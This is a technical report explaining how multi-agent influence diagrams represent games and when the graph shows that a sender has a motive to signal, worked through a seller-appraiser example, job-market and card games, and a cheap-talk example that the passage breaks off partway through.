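# Signaling in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams: When an Agent Has a Motive to Communicate What It Knows

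## How a multi-agent influence diagram represents a game

In game theory, signaling means choosing an action partly for what another agent will learn from it. For example, a worker might take a degree so that employers will think them diligent, or a card player might bet high so that the others will believe they have a strong hand. Whether an agent has a motive to signal depends on who knows what, who moves when and who cares about which outcome. A multi-agent influence diagram (MAID) represents all of this in a single graph. Avi Pfeffer and Ya'akov Gal showed in 2007 that signaling appears in such a graph as a set of paths. Signaling is one of four patterns that can give an agent a reason to prefer one action over another, as Antos and Pfeffer recount in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games* (2012). Reading those paths requires knowing what the nodes and arrows mean and when information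 can travel between two nodes.

### Nodes and arrows

Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, introduced MAIDs as an extension of the influence diagram, a graph that represents a single agent's decision problem. Ross Shachter had recognized in 1986 that influence diagrams could represent several agents, but according to Koller and Milch, the idea was then not pursued for some time.

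In the first example, Alice wants an ocean view from the patio she is planning, but her neighbor Bob's tree is in the way. Alice can poison the tree. Bob cannot tell whether she has, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor. Alice then decides whether to build the patio, knowing whether a doctor came but not how the tree is doing. In the diagram, ovals stand for chance variables (the tree's sickness and its death), rectangles for decisions, and diamonds for utilities, which are the agents' payoffs, and the arrows between them never form a loop.

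What an arrow means depends on the node it points to:

- Into a chance node, it means that the probabilities of that event depend on the node at the arrow's tail. Poison makes sickness likelier.
- Into a decision node, it means that the agent knows the value at the tail when it chooses. The choice can depend on nothing else.
- Into a utility node, it means that the payoff is a function of the value at the tail. Utility nodes have no outgoing arrows, and an agent with several of them adds them up.

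The nodes with arrows into a given node are its parents. Bob's decision has the tree's sickness as a parent but not the poisoning, and the missing arrow is enough to show that he doesn't know about the poisoning when he decides. In *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, Fox (2024) considers this an advantage over the game tree, the standard picture of a game, which shows the same ignorance with a special marking around branches the agent cannot tell apart.

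Koller and Milch mainly wanted faster computation. A game tree splits at every decision and every observed chance event, so it grows exponentially with their number. In their test game, landowners along a new road each decide what to build and care only about their own and neighboring plots. With 34 landowners, the tree would have $3^{68}$ end points, but their MAID method found an equilibrium in about an hour and 21 minutes. However, when earlier moves change which decisions come up later, a naively drawn MAID can be exponentially larger than the tree. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the formalism to groups of learning agents.

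### The running game

This report uses one small game as its example throughout. The game has a sender S, a receiver R and a chance variable V. V is the key variable, the one R may learn about from S's action. V is H with probability 0.4 and L with probability 0.6. S sees V and sends one of two messages, h or l. R sees the message but not V, and guesses V. R gets 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. S gets $t$ if the guess is correct, plus $g$ if the guess is H, whether or not it is correct. The default values are $t = 2$ and $g = 6$.

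S could be a seller who knows whether an item is high or low quality, and R could be an appraiser whose fee depends on accuracy. The seller benefits somewhat from an accurate appraisal and much more from a high one.

| V | R's guess | S's payoff | S's payoff at $t=2$, $g=6$ | R's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | H | $t + g$ | 8 | 1 |
| H | L | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L | H | $g$ | 6 | 0 |
| L | L | $t$ | 2 | 1 |

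The MAID has five nodes: V, S's decision $D_S$ (the message), R's decision $D_R$ (the guess), and the utilities $U_S$ and $U_R$. An arrow runs from V to $D_S$ because S sees V, and another runs from $D_S$ to $D_R$ because R sees the message. $D_R$ has arrows to both utilities. V has an arrow to $U_R$ because whether the guess is right depends on V. V has an arrow to $U_S$ only when $t$ is above 0, because at $t = 0$ S's payoff, which is either $g$ or nothing, depends only on the guess.

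There is no arrow from V to $D_R$, so R does not observe V directly. There is also no arrow from $D_S$ to either utility, so the message affects payoffs only through what R does after seeing it. The labels h and l have no built-in meaning, and the rules allow S to send h when V is L.

### Strategies and equilibrium

The MAID specifies probabilities for the chance nodes and formulas for the utilities, but not how agents choose at the decision nodes. A decision rule gives a probability distribution over the actions available at a decision node for every combination of values of the node's parents. An agent's strategy consists of a rule for each of its decisions, and a strategy profile $\sigma$ consists of a strategy for every agent. In the running game each agent decides once, so S's strategy is a rule $\sigma_S(m \mid v)$ for choosing a message $m$ given the value $v$ of V, and R's is a rule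 $\sigma_R(a \mid m)$ for choosing a guess $a$ given the message.

A decision node with a rule in place works just like a chance node. With every blank filled, the MAID becomes a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable has a probability distribution given its parents. The probability of any full course of play is then the product of these distributions:

$$P^{\sigma}(v, m, a) = P(v)\,\sigma_S(m \mid v)\,\sigma_R(a \mid m)$$

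Larger games work the same way, with one factor for each chance node and each decision. An agent's expected utility is its payoff averaged over this distribution. Writing $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise,

$$EU_R(\sigma) = \sum_{v,m,a} P^{\sigma}(v,m,a)\,\mathbf{1}[a = v]$$

$$EU_S(\sigma) = \sum_{v,m,a} P^{\sigma}(v,m,a)\,\big(t\,\mathbf{1}[a = v] + g\,\mathbf{1}[a = \mathrm{H}]\big)$$

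Suppose S sends h when V is H and l when V is L, and R guesses accordingly. R is always right, so its expected utility is 1, and S's expected utility is $0.4 \times 8 + 0.6 \times 2 = 4.4$. The concept of equilibrium addresses whether both agents would stick to these rules.

*Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Milch and Koller, 2008) defines a strategy as a best response if no other strategy gives the agent a higher expected utility when everyone else's strategies are held fixed. A strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium if every agent's strategy is a best response to the rest. A game may have no such equilibrium if an agent forgets its own earlier moves or observations. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) restates a condition on what agents remember that guarantees at least one equilibrium. Any game in which each agent decides only once meets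 this condition, so the running game has an equilibrium at every value of $t$ and $g$.

A game may have several equilibria, and they can differ in how much the receiver learns. Fox analyzes a version of Michael Spence's job-market game, whose graph resembles the running game's. A worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and chooses whether to go to university. The firm sees whether the worker has a degree, but not whether they are hard-working, and decides whether to hire them. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and going to university lowers the worker's payoff by 1 if they are hard-working and 2 if they are lazy. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one and loses 1 from turning a hard worker away.

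In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university and the firm hires people without degrees. In another, everybody goes, because the firm hires graduates but hires non-graduates with probability at most 3/5. The firm learns nothing about temperament in either case. The degree does carry information in a third equilibrium, where lazy workers don't go, hard-working ones go half the time, and the firm hires every graduate and hires non-graduates with probability 4/5. A non-graduate is then hard-working with probability 1/3, which leaves the firm indifferent between hiring and rejecting, and a hard worker has an expected payoff of 4 with or without the degree.

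The same graph with the same numbers can support equilibria with and without signaling. The deterrence game in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) has eight equilibria, and in one of them the deterring side sends an explicit warning when its capabilities are strong and a vague one otherwise. A graph can establish only whether there is a path for information to travel.

### Blocked paths

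A path in a graph is a sequence of distinct nodes, each joined to the next by an arrow pointing in either direction. D-separation tests whether information can flow along a path, given what someone has already observed. It is based on three small shapes, which Fox explains using the example of a wet pavement. The season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which wets the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery.

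| Shape | Example | Middle node not observed | Middle node observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | rain → wet → slippery | open | blocked |
| Common cause | sprinkler ← season → rain | open | blocked |
| Common effect | sprinkler → wet ← rain | blocked | open |

In the chain, learning that it rained raises the probability that the pavement is slippery, but only because rain makes the pavement more likely to be wet. Someone who already knows that the pavement is wet learns nothing more about its slipperiness from the rain. With the common cause, a running sprinkler is evidence about the season and therefore about rain, but it tells someone who already knows the season nothing more about rain.

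The common effect works the other way round. If the season is known, the sprinkler and the rain are independent until someone sees that the pavement is wet. Learning that the sprinkler was off then makes rain much more likely, because something must have wetted the pavement. Observing a later consequence of the middle node, such as a slippery pavement, has the same effect.

Longer paths are made up of these shapes, and a single blocking node blocks the whole path. If the observed variables block every path between X and Y, they d-separate X from Y, which makes X and Y independent given those observations under any probabilities that fit the graph. If some path is open, according to Hammond and colleagues, X and Y are dependent in at least one distribution that fits the graph. Information can therefore flow along an open path, but whether it does depends on the probabilities.

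In the running game, V is a common cause of $D_S$ and $U_R$, forming the path $D_S$ ← V → $U_R$. R does not observe V, so the path is open, and the message can carry information about which guess will succeed. If R could observe V, the path would be blocked and the message would give R no additional information.

### When an observation helps

The value of information, a notion dating back to Ronald Howard in 1966, is the highest utility an agent can expect if it observes a variable before deciding, minus the highest it can expect if it does not. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) illustrate this with a coin in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems*. Someone who earns 1 for calling the coin correctly can expect 0.5 without seeing it and 1 after seeing it, so the observation is worth 0.5. Similarly, R's best guess without seeing V is L, which is right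 with probability 0.6. Seeing V would raise that probability to 1, so V is worth 0.4 to R.

The graph alone often shows that an observation is worthless. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact test for a problem with one decision. Observing X can help only if the decision has a directed path to the agent's utility, and X has an open path to that utility given the decision and everything else the agent observes. The paper also proves that whenever a graph passes this test, some choice of probabilities and payoffs makes X worth observing, so the test cannot be improved. Suppose a coin influences nothing except the choice of someone who sees it. Once the choice is made, the coin provides no further information about the payoff, so the agent can ignore it.

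X can pass the test even if it is uninformative by itself. In one construction that Carey and colleagues review, an agent must name a random bit U. It observes another random bit Z, and also W, which is 1 when Z and U differ and 0 when they match. Neither Z nor W alone gives any information about U, but together they determine it. Observing Z therefore raises the agent's expected utility from 0.5 to 1. W is a common effect of Z and U, and the path Z → W ← U is open because the agent observes W.

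When an agent makes several decisions, deleting one useless arrow can make another useless. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (2022) therefore repeats the test until no more arrows can be deleted, for problems in which the agent remembers the important parts of its past. Carey and colleagues left the general case open. The running game does not require repeating the test.

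Milch and Koller show that, with several agents, the same test identifies what an agent can ignore at a decision, whatever strategies the others play. Here, an agent can ignore an observation if some optimal rule doesn't use it, even if other optimal rules do.

The message R receives passes the test because of the open path through V, but its value depends on how S chooses it. It is worth nothing to R if S sends h whatever it sees, and the full 0.4 if S sends h for H and l for L. Koller and Milch make the same point with a card game in which one player sees a card and bets, and the other sees only the bet. The second player still has to know the first player's decision rule to work out what to infer from the bet about the card.

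Koller and Milch also turn this into a graphical test. To find out whether R needs to know S's rule, we add an extra parent to $D_S$, representing the choice of rule, and look for an open path from it to $U_R$, R's utility, given what R knows and does. One such path enters $D_S$, goes back up to V and comes down to $U_R$. It is open at $D_S$, a common effect of V and the new parent, because R sees the message. S also needs to know R's rule, because R's guess directly affects $U_S$. Koller and Milch's method can settle decisions one at a time if such dependencies don't form a cycle. The dependencies in the running game form a cycle, so the two rules have to be worked out together.

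## The paths that make up the signaling pattern

An open path from the message to R's payoff means that R could learn something useful from S, but not that S has a reason to tell R anything. In *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, Pfeffer and Gal (2007) asked more broadly what must be true of a game for an agent to care about its decision.

Caring has an exact meaning here. A decision of agent $i$ is motivated if, for some information the agent may have, two available actions give it different expected utility:

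$$EU_i(d_1 \mid q) \neq EU_i(d_2 \mid q) \quad \text{for some } q, d_1, d_2$$

Here $q$ is one combination of values of the decision's parents, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are two actions, and the other agents' strategies stay fixed. If an agent's decision is unmotivated, the agent does no worse by choosing at random, whatever it knows.

Whether an agent has reason to care about its decision depends on how the other agents might play. If R guessed H on seeing h for no reason, S would care about its message even in a game where S knew nothing. Pfeffer and Gal therefore assume that all agents play well-distinguishing (WD) strategies, which do not vary with information that makes no difference to the agent's utility. They prove that, under this assumption, every motivated decision takes part in at least one of four reasoning patterns, each of which is a set of paths in the MAID. A decision that takes part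 in at least one pattern is called effective.

### Four reasons to care about a decision

The table shows a small graph for each pattern, with S as the agent whose motive is in question. X is an extra chance variable that R observes.

| Pattern | Arrows | S's reason to care |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | $D_S$ → $U_S$ | The action changes S's own payoff |
| Manipulation | $D_S$ → $D_R$ → $U_S$ and $D_S$ → $U_R$ ← $D_R$ | The action changes which choice pays best for R |
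| Signaling | $D_S$ → $D_R$ → $U_S$ and $D_S$ ← V → $U_R$ ← $D_R$, with V → $U_S$ | The action changes what R believes about something S knows |
| Revealing-denying | $D_S$ → X → $D_R$ → $U_S$ and X ← V → $U_R$ ← $D_R$ | The action changes how well R can observe V |

The seller and the appraiser can illustrate all four reasoning patterns. A seller who pays for a repair feels the cost whatever the appraiser does, which is a direct effect. Antos and Pfeffer explain in *Using Reasoning Patterns to Help Humans Solve Complex Games* (2009) that "direct" means no other agent's decision comes between the decision and the payoff. The effect may still be uncertain, and other things may also affect the payoff. A seller who offers the appraiser a bonus for a high appraisal is manipulating the appraiser in the technical sense, even if the offer is open and nobody is fooled. A seller who knows the quality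 and chooses what to tell the appraiser is signaling. A seller who doesn't know the quality, but decides whether the appraiser may open the case and look inside, is revealing or denying information.

Except in a direct effect, S's action has to reach R, and R's decision has to matter to S. What separates signaling from manipulation and revealing-denying is why R should respond to the action. R has a use for what it sees only if there is an open path from there to its own payoff, and the path from $D_S$ to $U_R$ that avoids $D_R$ can take three shapes:

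- In manipulation, every arrow on it points forward, from the action to R's payoff. The bonus changes what the appraiser earns.
- In signaling, it starts backward, up the arrow into $D_S$, and comes down again from V. The seller's message changes neither the item nor the appraiser's fee, only what the appraiser believes.
- In revealing-denying, it starts forward but meets an opposing arrow at X, a common effect of S's action and V. R sees X, which opens the path, and S need not know V.

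Every path has one of three shapes. It goes forward the whole way, starts forward and later meets an opposing arrow, or starts backward.

One decision can belong to several patterns. Antos and Pfeffer found all four in a game where a principal hires a worker twice. The worker's type is either good or bad, and the principal cannot see which. Good workers prefer high effort and bad ones prefer low effort, though the price offered also affects their choice. The outcome of the first task changes the worker's reputation, which the principal considers before making the second offer.

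Every decision in this game has a direct effect. The principal manipulates the worker, since a higher price makes effort more attractive. The worker's first effort signals its type, and a good worker wants the principal to recognize that type and pay more the second time. The principal's first offer is also an experiment. If it is very high, both types may work hard and the principal learns little, while a moderate offer may separate them. This is revealing-denying in which the principal gathers information for its own later decision.

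The least obvious pattern Antos and Pfeffer list is a signal from the principal to the worker. Reputation is most likely to change when it is medium. A worker who believes its reputation is low may think effort is pointless, and one who believes it is high has less reason to protect it. A principal who knows the reputation is medium therefore wants the worker to know it too, and can signal this through the first price. The graph provides only the paths, and Antos and Pfeffer note that they supplied these explanations themselves.

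### The conditions for signaling

S's decision takes part in the signaling pattern, with V as the key variable, if four conditions hold:

1. A directed path runs from $D_S$ to $D_R$ without passing through another decision.
2. A directed path runs from $D_R$ to $U_S$.
3. A back-door path runs from $D_S$ through V to $U_R$, and it is open given R's decision and whatever R observes that is not downstream of $D_S$.
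4. A path runs from V to $U_S$, and it is open given S's decision and whatever else S observes that is not downstream of V.

Any other decision along these paths must also be effective, because an agent with no reason to prefer one action over another has no reason to pass on information.

The running game meets all four conditions. To make each arrow's contribution easier to see, let $g$ be 1 instead of 6, with $t$ still at 2, so that S has a clear motive. When V is H, S then gets 3 if R guesses correctly and 0 if not. When V is L, S gets 2 if R guesses correctly and 1 if not. If R takes the messages at face value, sending the wrong one lowers S's payoff by 3 when V is H and by 1 when V is L, so S's decision is motivated. No arrow runs from the message to either payoff, and signaling is the only pattern $D_S$ takes part in, so without signaling S has no reason to care which message it sends.

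**The message reaches R.** If we delete $D_S$ → $D_R$, R no longer sees the message and always guesses L, the more likely value. S gets 0 when V is H and 2 when V is L, whichever message it sends.

This condition still holds if the path includes a chance event, such as a noisy phone line, but not if it includes another agent's decision. If S's message goes to an assistant who decides what to tell R, S is not signaling to R under the definition. S may still be signaling to the assistant if V also matters to the assistant's payoff. The path from the assistant's decision to $U_S$ may pass through R's decision.

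**R's decision matters to S.** If we delete $D_R$ → $U_S$, S's payoff can depend only on V, as if the seller received a fixed sum for each item, with a larger sum for good items. S can still inform R perfectly, but gains nothing by doing so.

**S's message can give R useful information.** The back-door path $D_S$ ← V → $U_R$ has two arrows, and deleting either one removes the motive. Without V → $D_S$, S does not observe V. S would still like R to guess correctly but has no information to share, so R relies on the initial probabilities and guesses L. Without V → $U_R$, R's payoff depends only on its guess. For example, if R earned 1 for every guess of L, it would guess L regardless of what S told it about V.

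R's other observations can also close this path, as they do when R sees V itself, but partial knowledge of V does not close it. Suppose R has a test of the item that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the item is good or bad. R's best guess then follows the test and is right with probability 0.8. A fully informative message would raise that to 1, so it is worth 0.2 to R, compared with 0.4 without the test. The path is still open because the test result is only a consequence of V.

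The condition leaves out observations downstream of $D_S$ because the signal travels through them. If R hears a garbled version of the message, R learns about V from that version, so it shouldn't count as something R knows independently.

**V matters to S.** Deleting V → $U_S$ means setting $t$ to 0. S then gets 1 if R guesses H and 0 if R guesses L, whatever V is. S still cares what R guesses, but it no longer has a reason to make its message depend on V. If R believed the messages, S would always send h, so R would learn nothing from h and would go back to guessing L.

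This condition also depends on what else S observes. Suppose the workshop an item comes from affects its quality, S sees both the workshop and the quality, and S's payoff depends on the workshop and the guess but not on quality itself. Quality then fails the condition, because its only remaining connection to $U_S$ runs back through the workshop, which S already knows. The workshop passes, so S may have a motive to signal where the item was made. R would learn something about quality from that signal, but S has no motive to tell R whether this particular item is better or worse than the workshop's usual standard.

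If S did not know the workshop, the path through it would be open. A good item would then be evidence of a good workshop, and S could have a reason to let its message vary with quality.

**R's guess must affect R's payoff.** The arrow $D_R$ → $U_R$ therefore matters, although none of the four conditions mentions it. If we delete it, R's payoff depends only on V. The back-door path is intact and all four conditions still hold, but R has no reason to prefer one guess over the other or to use the message. Antos and Pfeffer handle this by treating a decision that takes part in no pattern as a random choice and deleting the arrows into it. This removes $D_S$ → $D_R$, and therefore the signaling pattern.

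### Why S's own decision counts as given

The fourth condition requires a path that is open given S's decision, among other variables. Antos and Pfeffer's pseudocode for detecting the pattern lists S's other observations as the variables that can block the path but omits the decision, which makes a large difference.

If the fourth condition did not mention S's decision, the path V → $D_S$ → $D_R$ → $U_S$ would satisfy it. V always leads to $D_S$ in some way, the first condition requires a path from $D_S$ to $D_R$, and the second requires one from $D_R$ to $U_S$. The fourth condition would therefore rule out nothing that the first two allow, and S would count as having a motive to signal V even at $t = 0$.

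Antos and Pfeffer's own card game shows that they cannot have meant this. A sender sees a card that is high, medium or low and tells a receiver, truthfully or not, which it is. The receiver wins \$10 for naming the card correctly. The sender gets \$10 if the receiver says high, \$5 for medium and \$2 for low, whatever the card is. According to Antos and Pfeffer, the sender takes part in no reasoning pattern and has no reason to tell the truth. That conclusion requires ignoring the path from the card through the sender's own message, which is blocked if the sender's decision is counted as given.

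The same reading preserves the signals that the paper reports. In the hiring game, a worker's type affects how much it enjoys effort, so a path connects type to the worker's payoff without passing through the first effort decision. The worker's current reputation affects its later reputation, which affects the second offer and the principal's payoff, so a path also connects current reputation to the principal's payoff without passing through the first price.

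A more general argument also supports this reading. S will let its message depend on V only if observing V is useful to S. The fourth condition is therefore the test for a useful observation, applied to S, and that test takes the decision as given.

R's decision has to count as given for a similar reason. In revealing-denying, the path $D_S$ → X ← V → $U_R$ is open only if X or something downstream of it is given. The pseudocode leaves everything downstream of $D_S$, including X, out of the given variables, so read literally it would reject the simplest example of the pattern. Counting $D_R$, which is downstream of X, as given opens the path.

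The pseudocode needs a third correction. The back-door path has to start at S's decision, $D_S$, and pass through V. The pseudocode starts it at V, but a back-door path must begin with an arrow pointing into its first node, and in the simplest signaling graph nothing points into V.

Verbal descriptions of the pattern also differ on the fourth condition. Antos and Pfeffer (2009) require only that the sender has access to a variable the receiver cares about. In *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games* (2008), they require the information to interest both agents, a condition that fits the card game.

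The full card game has a complication that the reading does not remove. A third player also sees the card and tries to predict the receiver's answer, and the receiver sees this prediction before answering. This creates another path from the card to the sender's payoff, through the prediction and the receiver's answer, that the sender's message does not block. If the prediction varies with the card, the sender's best message might too. Antos and Pfeffer argue that the third player will ignore the card because it does not affect that player's payoff. But the third player wants to match the receiver's answer, and knowing the card would help if the sender's message depended on it. The sender's reason for ignoring the card therefore relies on the third player ignoring it, and vice versa. This problem does not arise when the game has only the sender and the receiver.

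### From a possible motive to an actual one

In the opposite direction, Pfeffer and Gal proved that whenever one of the four patterns holds, the agent cares about its decision for some parameter values. The parameters are the payoffs and the probabilities of the chance events. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) distinguishes the graph alone, which it calls a "diagram", from the graph together with its parameters, which it calls a "model".

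One theorem shows that a decision that takes part in no pattern is unmotivated in every model with that diagram, as long as all agents play WD strategies. The converse theorem shows only that a decision that does take part in one is motivated in at least one model with that diagram, which may not be the model at hand. *PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), which presents a software package for analyzing influence diagrams, describes graphical tests in general as determining which properties a model with a given graph can have. Because of the converse theorem, any stricter test based on the graph alone would miss a case in which the decision is motivated.

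The running game has both kinds of model. With $g = 1$, S wants R to guess correctly, and in one equilibrium S sends h for H and l for L, and R believes the messages. S's expected utility is then $0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 2 = 2.4$, compared with 1.2 if R ignored the messages and always guessed L.

At the default $g = 6$, the diagram is the same, but S gains from a guess of H whatever V is. It gets 8 instead of 0 when V is H, and 6 instead of 2 when V is L. If one message made R more likely to guess H, S would always send that one, so R would learn nothing from it and its best guess would be L. The two messages also can't lead R to guess H with the same positive probability, because R guesses H only if it thinks H is at least 50% likely, and its beliefs after the different messages have to average out to 40%. In every equilibrium, then, R guesses L whatever it sees, and S has no reason to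 prefer one message. The diagram therefore contains the signaling pattern even though S has no motive to signal.

Antos and Pfeffer give two other examples of this. In one, the sender's best action is the same whatever it has observed, so the receiver should infer nothing from seeing it. Charging S a fee of 10 for sending l would have this effect in the running game, because no guess by R is worth more than 8 to S. The other is a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Setting $t = -1$ and $g = 0$ makes the running game zero-sum, with S losing 1 whenever R is right. All four conditions hold, since S cares about both V and the guess, but helping R can only hurt S. S can hold R's chance of being right to 0.6 by always sending the same message, and R can guarantee 0.6 by ignoring the message.

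Payoffs that allow a motive do not guarantee one. With $g = 1$, there is also an equilibrium in which S always sends h and R always guesses L. S has no motive to switch, because R wouldn't respond. In another, S sends l for H and h for L, and R interprets them accordingly. R is then always right and both agents do as well as when the labels match, although every message would be false if taken literally. The paths connect the message to V, but the agents' strategies determine what the message means and whether R should believe it.

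In their 2009 paper, Antos and Pfeffer measure the value of a signal as the extra utility the sender gets by changing the receiver's beliefs about the key variable, and through them the receiver's actions. Fox analyzes a job-market game with an equilibrium in which the degree carries information. In that equilibrium, the degree raises the chance of a job from 4/5 to 1. The job is worth 5, so by this measure the signal is worth 1.

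A degree also has a direct effect of −1 for hard workers and −2 for lazy ones. For hard workers the two effects cancel, which is why they are willing to get a degree half the time. Lazy workers would lose 1 overall, so they don't get one. The effects can be added here because the worker's payoff is the value of the job minus the cost of the degree. Antos and Pfeffer caution that adding effects does not work in general when two patterns share part of the graph.

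Often the payoffs are unknown and only the graph is available. *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2011) extends the four patterns to games in which players have private information and may disagree about the game itself. In its example, members of an intelligence agency collect information and pass it up to their superiors, and either none or exactly two of them are secretly working against the agency. A loyal member wants to know whom to suspect. Finding every equilibrium and comparing it with how people behave would take a lot of computation, so Antos and Pfeffer instead look for members whose decisions take part in manipulation, signaling or revealing-denying, and treat them as more likely suspects. The paths also show which piece of information each of them might have falsified.

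This helps an investigator decide where to look first without knowing exact payoffs. But a loyal member in the same position in the graph would have the same paths. To tell the two apart, the investigator would need to know what each stands to gain.

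## Why an agent has no motive to signal what it does not care about

At $t = 0$, the running game fails the fourth condition for signaling, because S gets 6 for a guess of H and nothing for a guess of L, whatever V is. The usual argument concludes that R should ignore the message, which is correct for this game. But the argument relies on an assumption about what agents do when they are indifferent, and in another game with the same graph, both agents can do better if R listens.

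### A sender that always wants the same guess

Let $p_h$ be the probability that R guesses H after seeing h, and $p_l$ the probability that it guesses H after seeing l. At $t = 0$, sending message $m$ gives S an expected utility of $6p_m$. This does not depend on V, so S ranks the two messages the same way whether V is H or L.

As under the default payoffs, S wants R to guess H in both cases, so the same argument applies. In every equilibrium, R guesses L whatever S sends, so R is right with probability 0.6 and S gets nothing.

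S's message may still vary with V. Suppose S sends h 50% of the time when V is H and 40% of the time when V is L. R then believes H is about 45% likely after h and 36% likely after l. The message carries some information, but R guesses L either way, so the information doesn't hurt S or help R.

Because R has only two guesses, S can rank all of R's possible responses by how likely R is to guess H. If S is equally willing to send two messages, R must be equally likely to guess H after either one, so R behaves the same way after both.

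### Well-distinguishing strategies

WD strategies exclude leaks of this kind. Pfeffer and Gal describe them as strategies in which "all the distinctions an agent makes really make a difference". To write this as a condition, we can split what agent $i$ observes at a decision into one observation, $x$, and everything else, $z$. If replacing $x$ with $x'$ leaves the expected utility of every action unchanged, the agent must treat the two alike:

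$$EU_i(d \mid x, z) = EU_i(d \mid x', z)\ \text{for every } d \;\Rightarrow\; \sigma_i(d \mid x, z) = \sigma_i(d \mid x', z)\ \text{for every } d$$

At $t = 0$, sending h is worth $6p_h$ and sending l is worth $6p_l$, whatever the value of V. If S uses a WD strategy, it therefore sends h equally often for both values of V, and R learns nothing about V.

For S's decision, a sketch of the proof of Pfeffer and Gal's theorem, that motivated decisions are effective under WD strategies, runs as follows:

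1. If the decision is motivated, two of S's actions give it different expected utility. An action can influence only what lies downstream of it, so a directed path must run from $D_S$ to $U_S$.
2. If one of these paths contains no other decision, S's decision has a direct effect and is therefore effective.
3. Otherwise, S's action affects its payoff only by changing what someone else does. Let R be the first agent whose choice responds to it. R plays a WD strategy, so what it sees of S's action must make a difference to its own utility. This requires an open path from S's action to $U_R$ that doesn't run through R's decision.
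4. If that path points forward all the way, the pattern is manipulation. If it starts forward and later meets an opposing arrow, the pattern is revealing-denying.
5. If it starts backward, R responds because S's action is evidence about some V that S has information about. The action is evidence about V only if S's choice varies with that information. S plays a WD strategy too, so the information must make a difference to S's utility, which requires an open path from V to $U_S$. Together, these paths form the signaling pattern.

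The proof uses the assumption twice, once to rule out R reacting to meaningless messages and once to rule out S varying its message with information that is useless to it.

According to Antos and Pfeffer, Pfeffer and Gal also proved that restricting agents to WD strategies always preserves at least one Nash equilibrium. When the graph alone shows that information is useless, this follows from a result by Milch and Koller, who identify arrows that a modeler can delete so that every equilibrium of the smaller game is also an equilibrium of the original. At $t = 0$, the modeler can delete V → $D_S$, because V is connected to $U_S$ only through S's own message. The message then carries no information about V, so the modeler can delete $D_S$ → $D_R$ as well. Without a message, R guesses L. Restoring the arrows gives neither agent a reason to change its behavior.

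The guarantee covers only one equilibrium. The original game may have others that disappear when the arrows are deleted.

### Two senses of caring about a variable

Antos and Pfeffer describe the information that WD strategies disregard as irrelevant to the decision in one paper, and as having no effect on the agent's utility in the other. These descriptions are not equivalent, because an agent's payoff may depend heavily on a variable that never affects which action is best.

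Suppose the seller in the running game receives a fixed payment of 5 for every high-quality item, whatever the appraiser says, plus the usual 6 if the appraiser guesses H. S's utility is then a function of V plus a function of R's guess $a$:

$$U_S = f(V) + w(a)$$

Its expected utility from sending message $m$ when V is $v$ is

$$EU_S(m \mid v) = f(v) + \sum_a \sigma_R(a \mid m)\,w(a)$$

The term $f(v)$ is the same for every message, so it cancels when S compares two messages. S would much rather have a good item than a bad one, but knowing which one it has doesn't help it choose a message. The table compares this case with three versions of the running game.

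| S's payoffs | V = H: guess H / guess L | V = L: guess H / guess L | Gain from H over L when V = H | Gain from H over L when V = L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t=0$, $g=6$ | 6 / 0 | 6 / 0 | 6 | 6 |
| The same, plus 5 when V is H | 11 / 5 | 6 / 0 | 6 | 6 |
| $t=2$, $g=6$ | 8 / 0 | 6 / 2 | 8 | 4 |
| $t=2$, $g=1$ | 3 / 0 | 1 / 2 | 3 | −1 |

S has the same gains in the first two rows, so the argument for $t = 0$ applies to both. With the fixed payment, R still guesses L in every equilibrium. S has an expected utility of $0.4 \times 5 = 2$ whatever it sends, and its decision is unmotivated.

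However, the graph with the fixed payment contains an arrow from V to $U_S$, so all four conditions for signaling hold. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows an effective decision to be unmotivated, but it means an arrow into $U_S$ is weaker evidence of a motive than it looks. The condition on WD strategies above also doesn't rule out S leaking information about V, because V changes the expected utility of both messages by 5. To rule out the leak, the condition would have to depend on differences in expected utility between actions.

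A modeler can avoid the problem by splitting the payoff into two utility nodes, one that depends only on V and one that depends only on the guess. Antos and Pfeffer's pseudocode checks S's utility nodes one at a time and reports signaling only if R's decision and V both have the required paths to the same node. After the split, no node meets both requirements, so the pseudocode no longer reports the pattern.

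In the third row, which has the default payoffs, S prefers the guess H for both values of V, but V changes how strongly. This difference could matter if sending a message reduced S's payoff, because S would give up as much as 8 for a guess of H when V is H but only as much as 4 when V is L. If sending a message doesn't reduce S's payoff, S sends whichever message is more likely to produce a guess of H, regardless of V. V reverses S's preference only in the last row, where S therefore has a motive to let its message depend on V.

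### Honest reports from an indifferent sender

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not directly affect anyone's payoff, it binds nobody and it cannot be checked. *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) studies such messages from senders whose payoff depends only on what the receiver does, such as salespeople on commission and politicians seeking election. The paper opens with a think tank advising a lawmaker, and a version of this example with different numbers shows where the argument for ignoring such a sender fails.

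One of two reforms is good and the other is bad. V, the number of the good one, is 1 or 2 with equal probability. S, the think tank, knows V and sends a report. R, the lawmaker, then adopts reform 1, reform 2 or neither. R gains 1 from the good reform, loses 2 from the bad one and gets 0 if it adopts neither. S gets 1 if R adopts either reform and 0 otherwise. The graph is the same as the running game's at $t = 0$.

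If R thinks a reform is good with probability $\mu$, adopting it has an expected value of $\mu - 2(1 - \mu)$, which is at least 0 only when $\mu$ is at least 2/3. Without information, $\mu$ is 1/2 for both reforms, so R adopts neither and both agents get 0.

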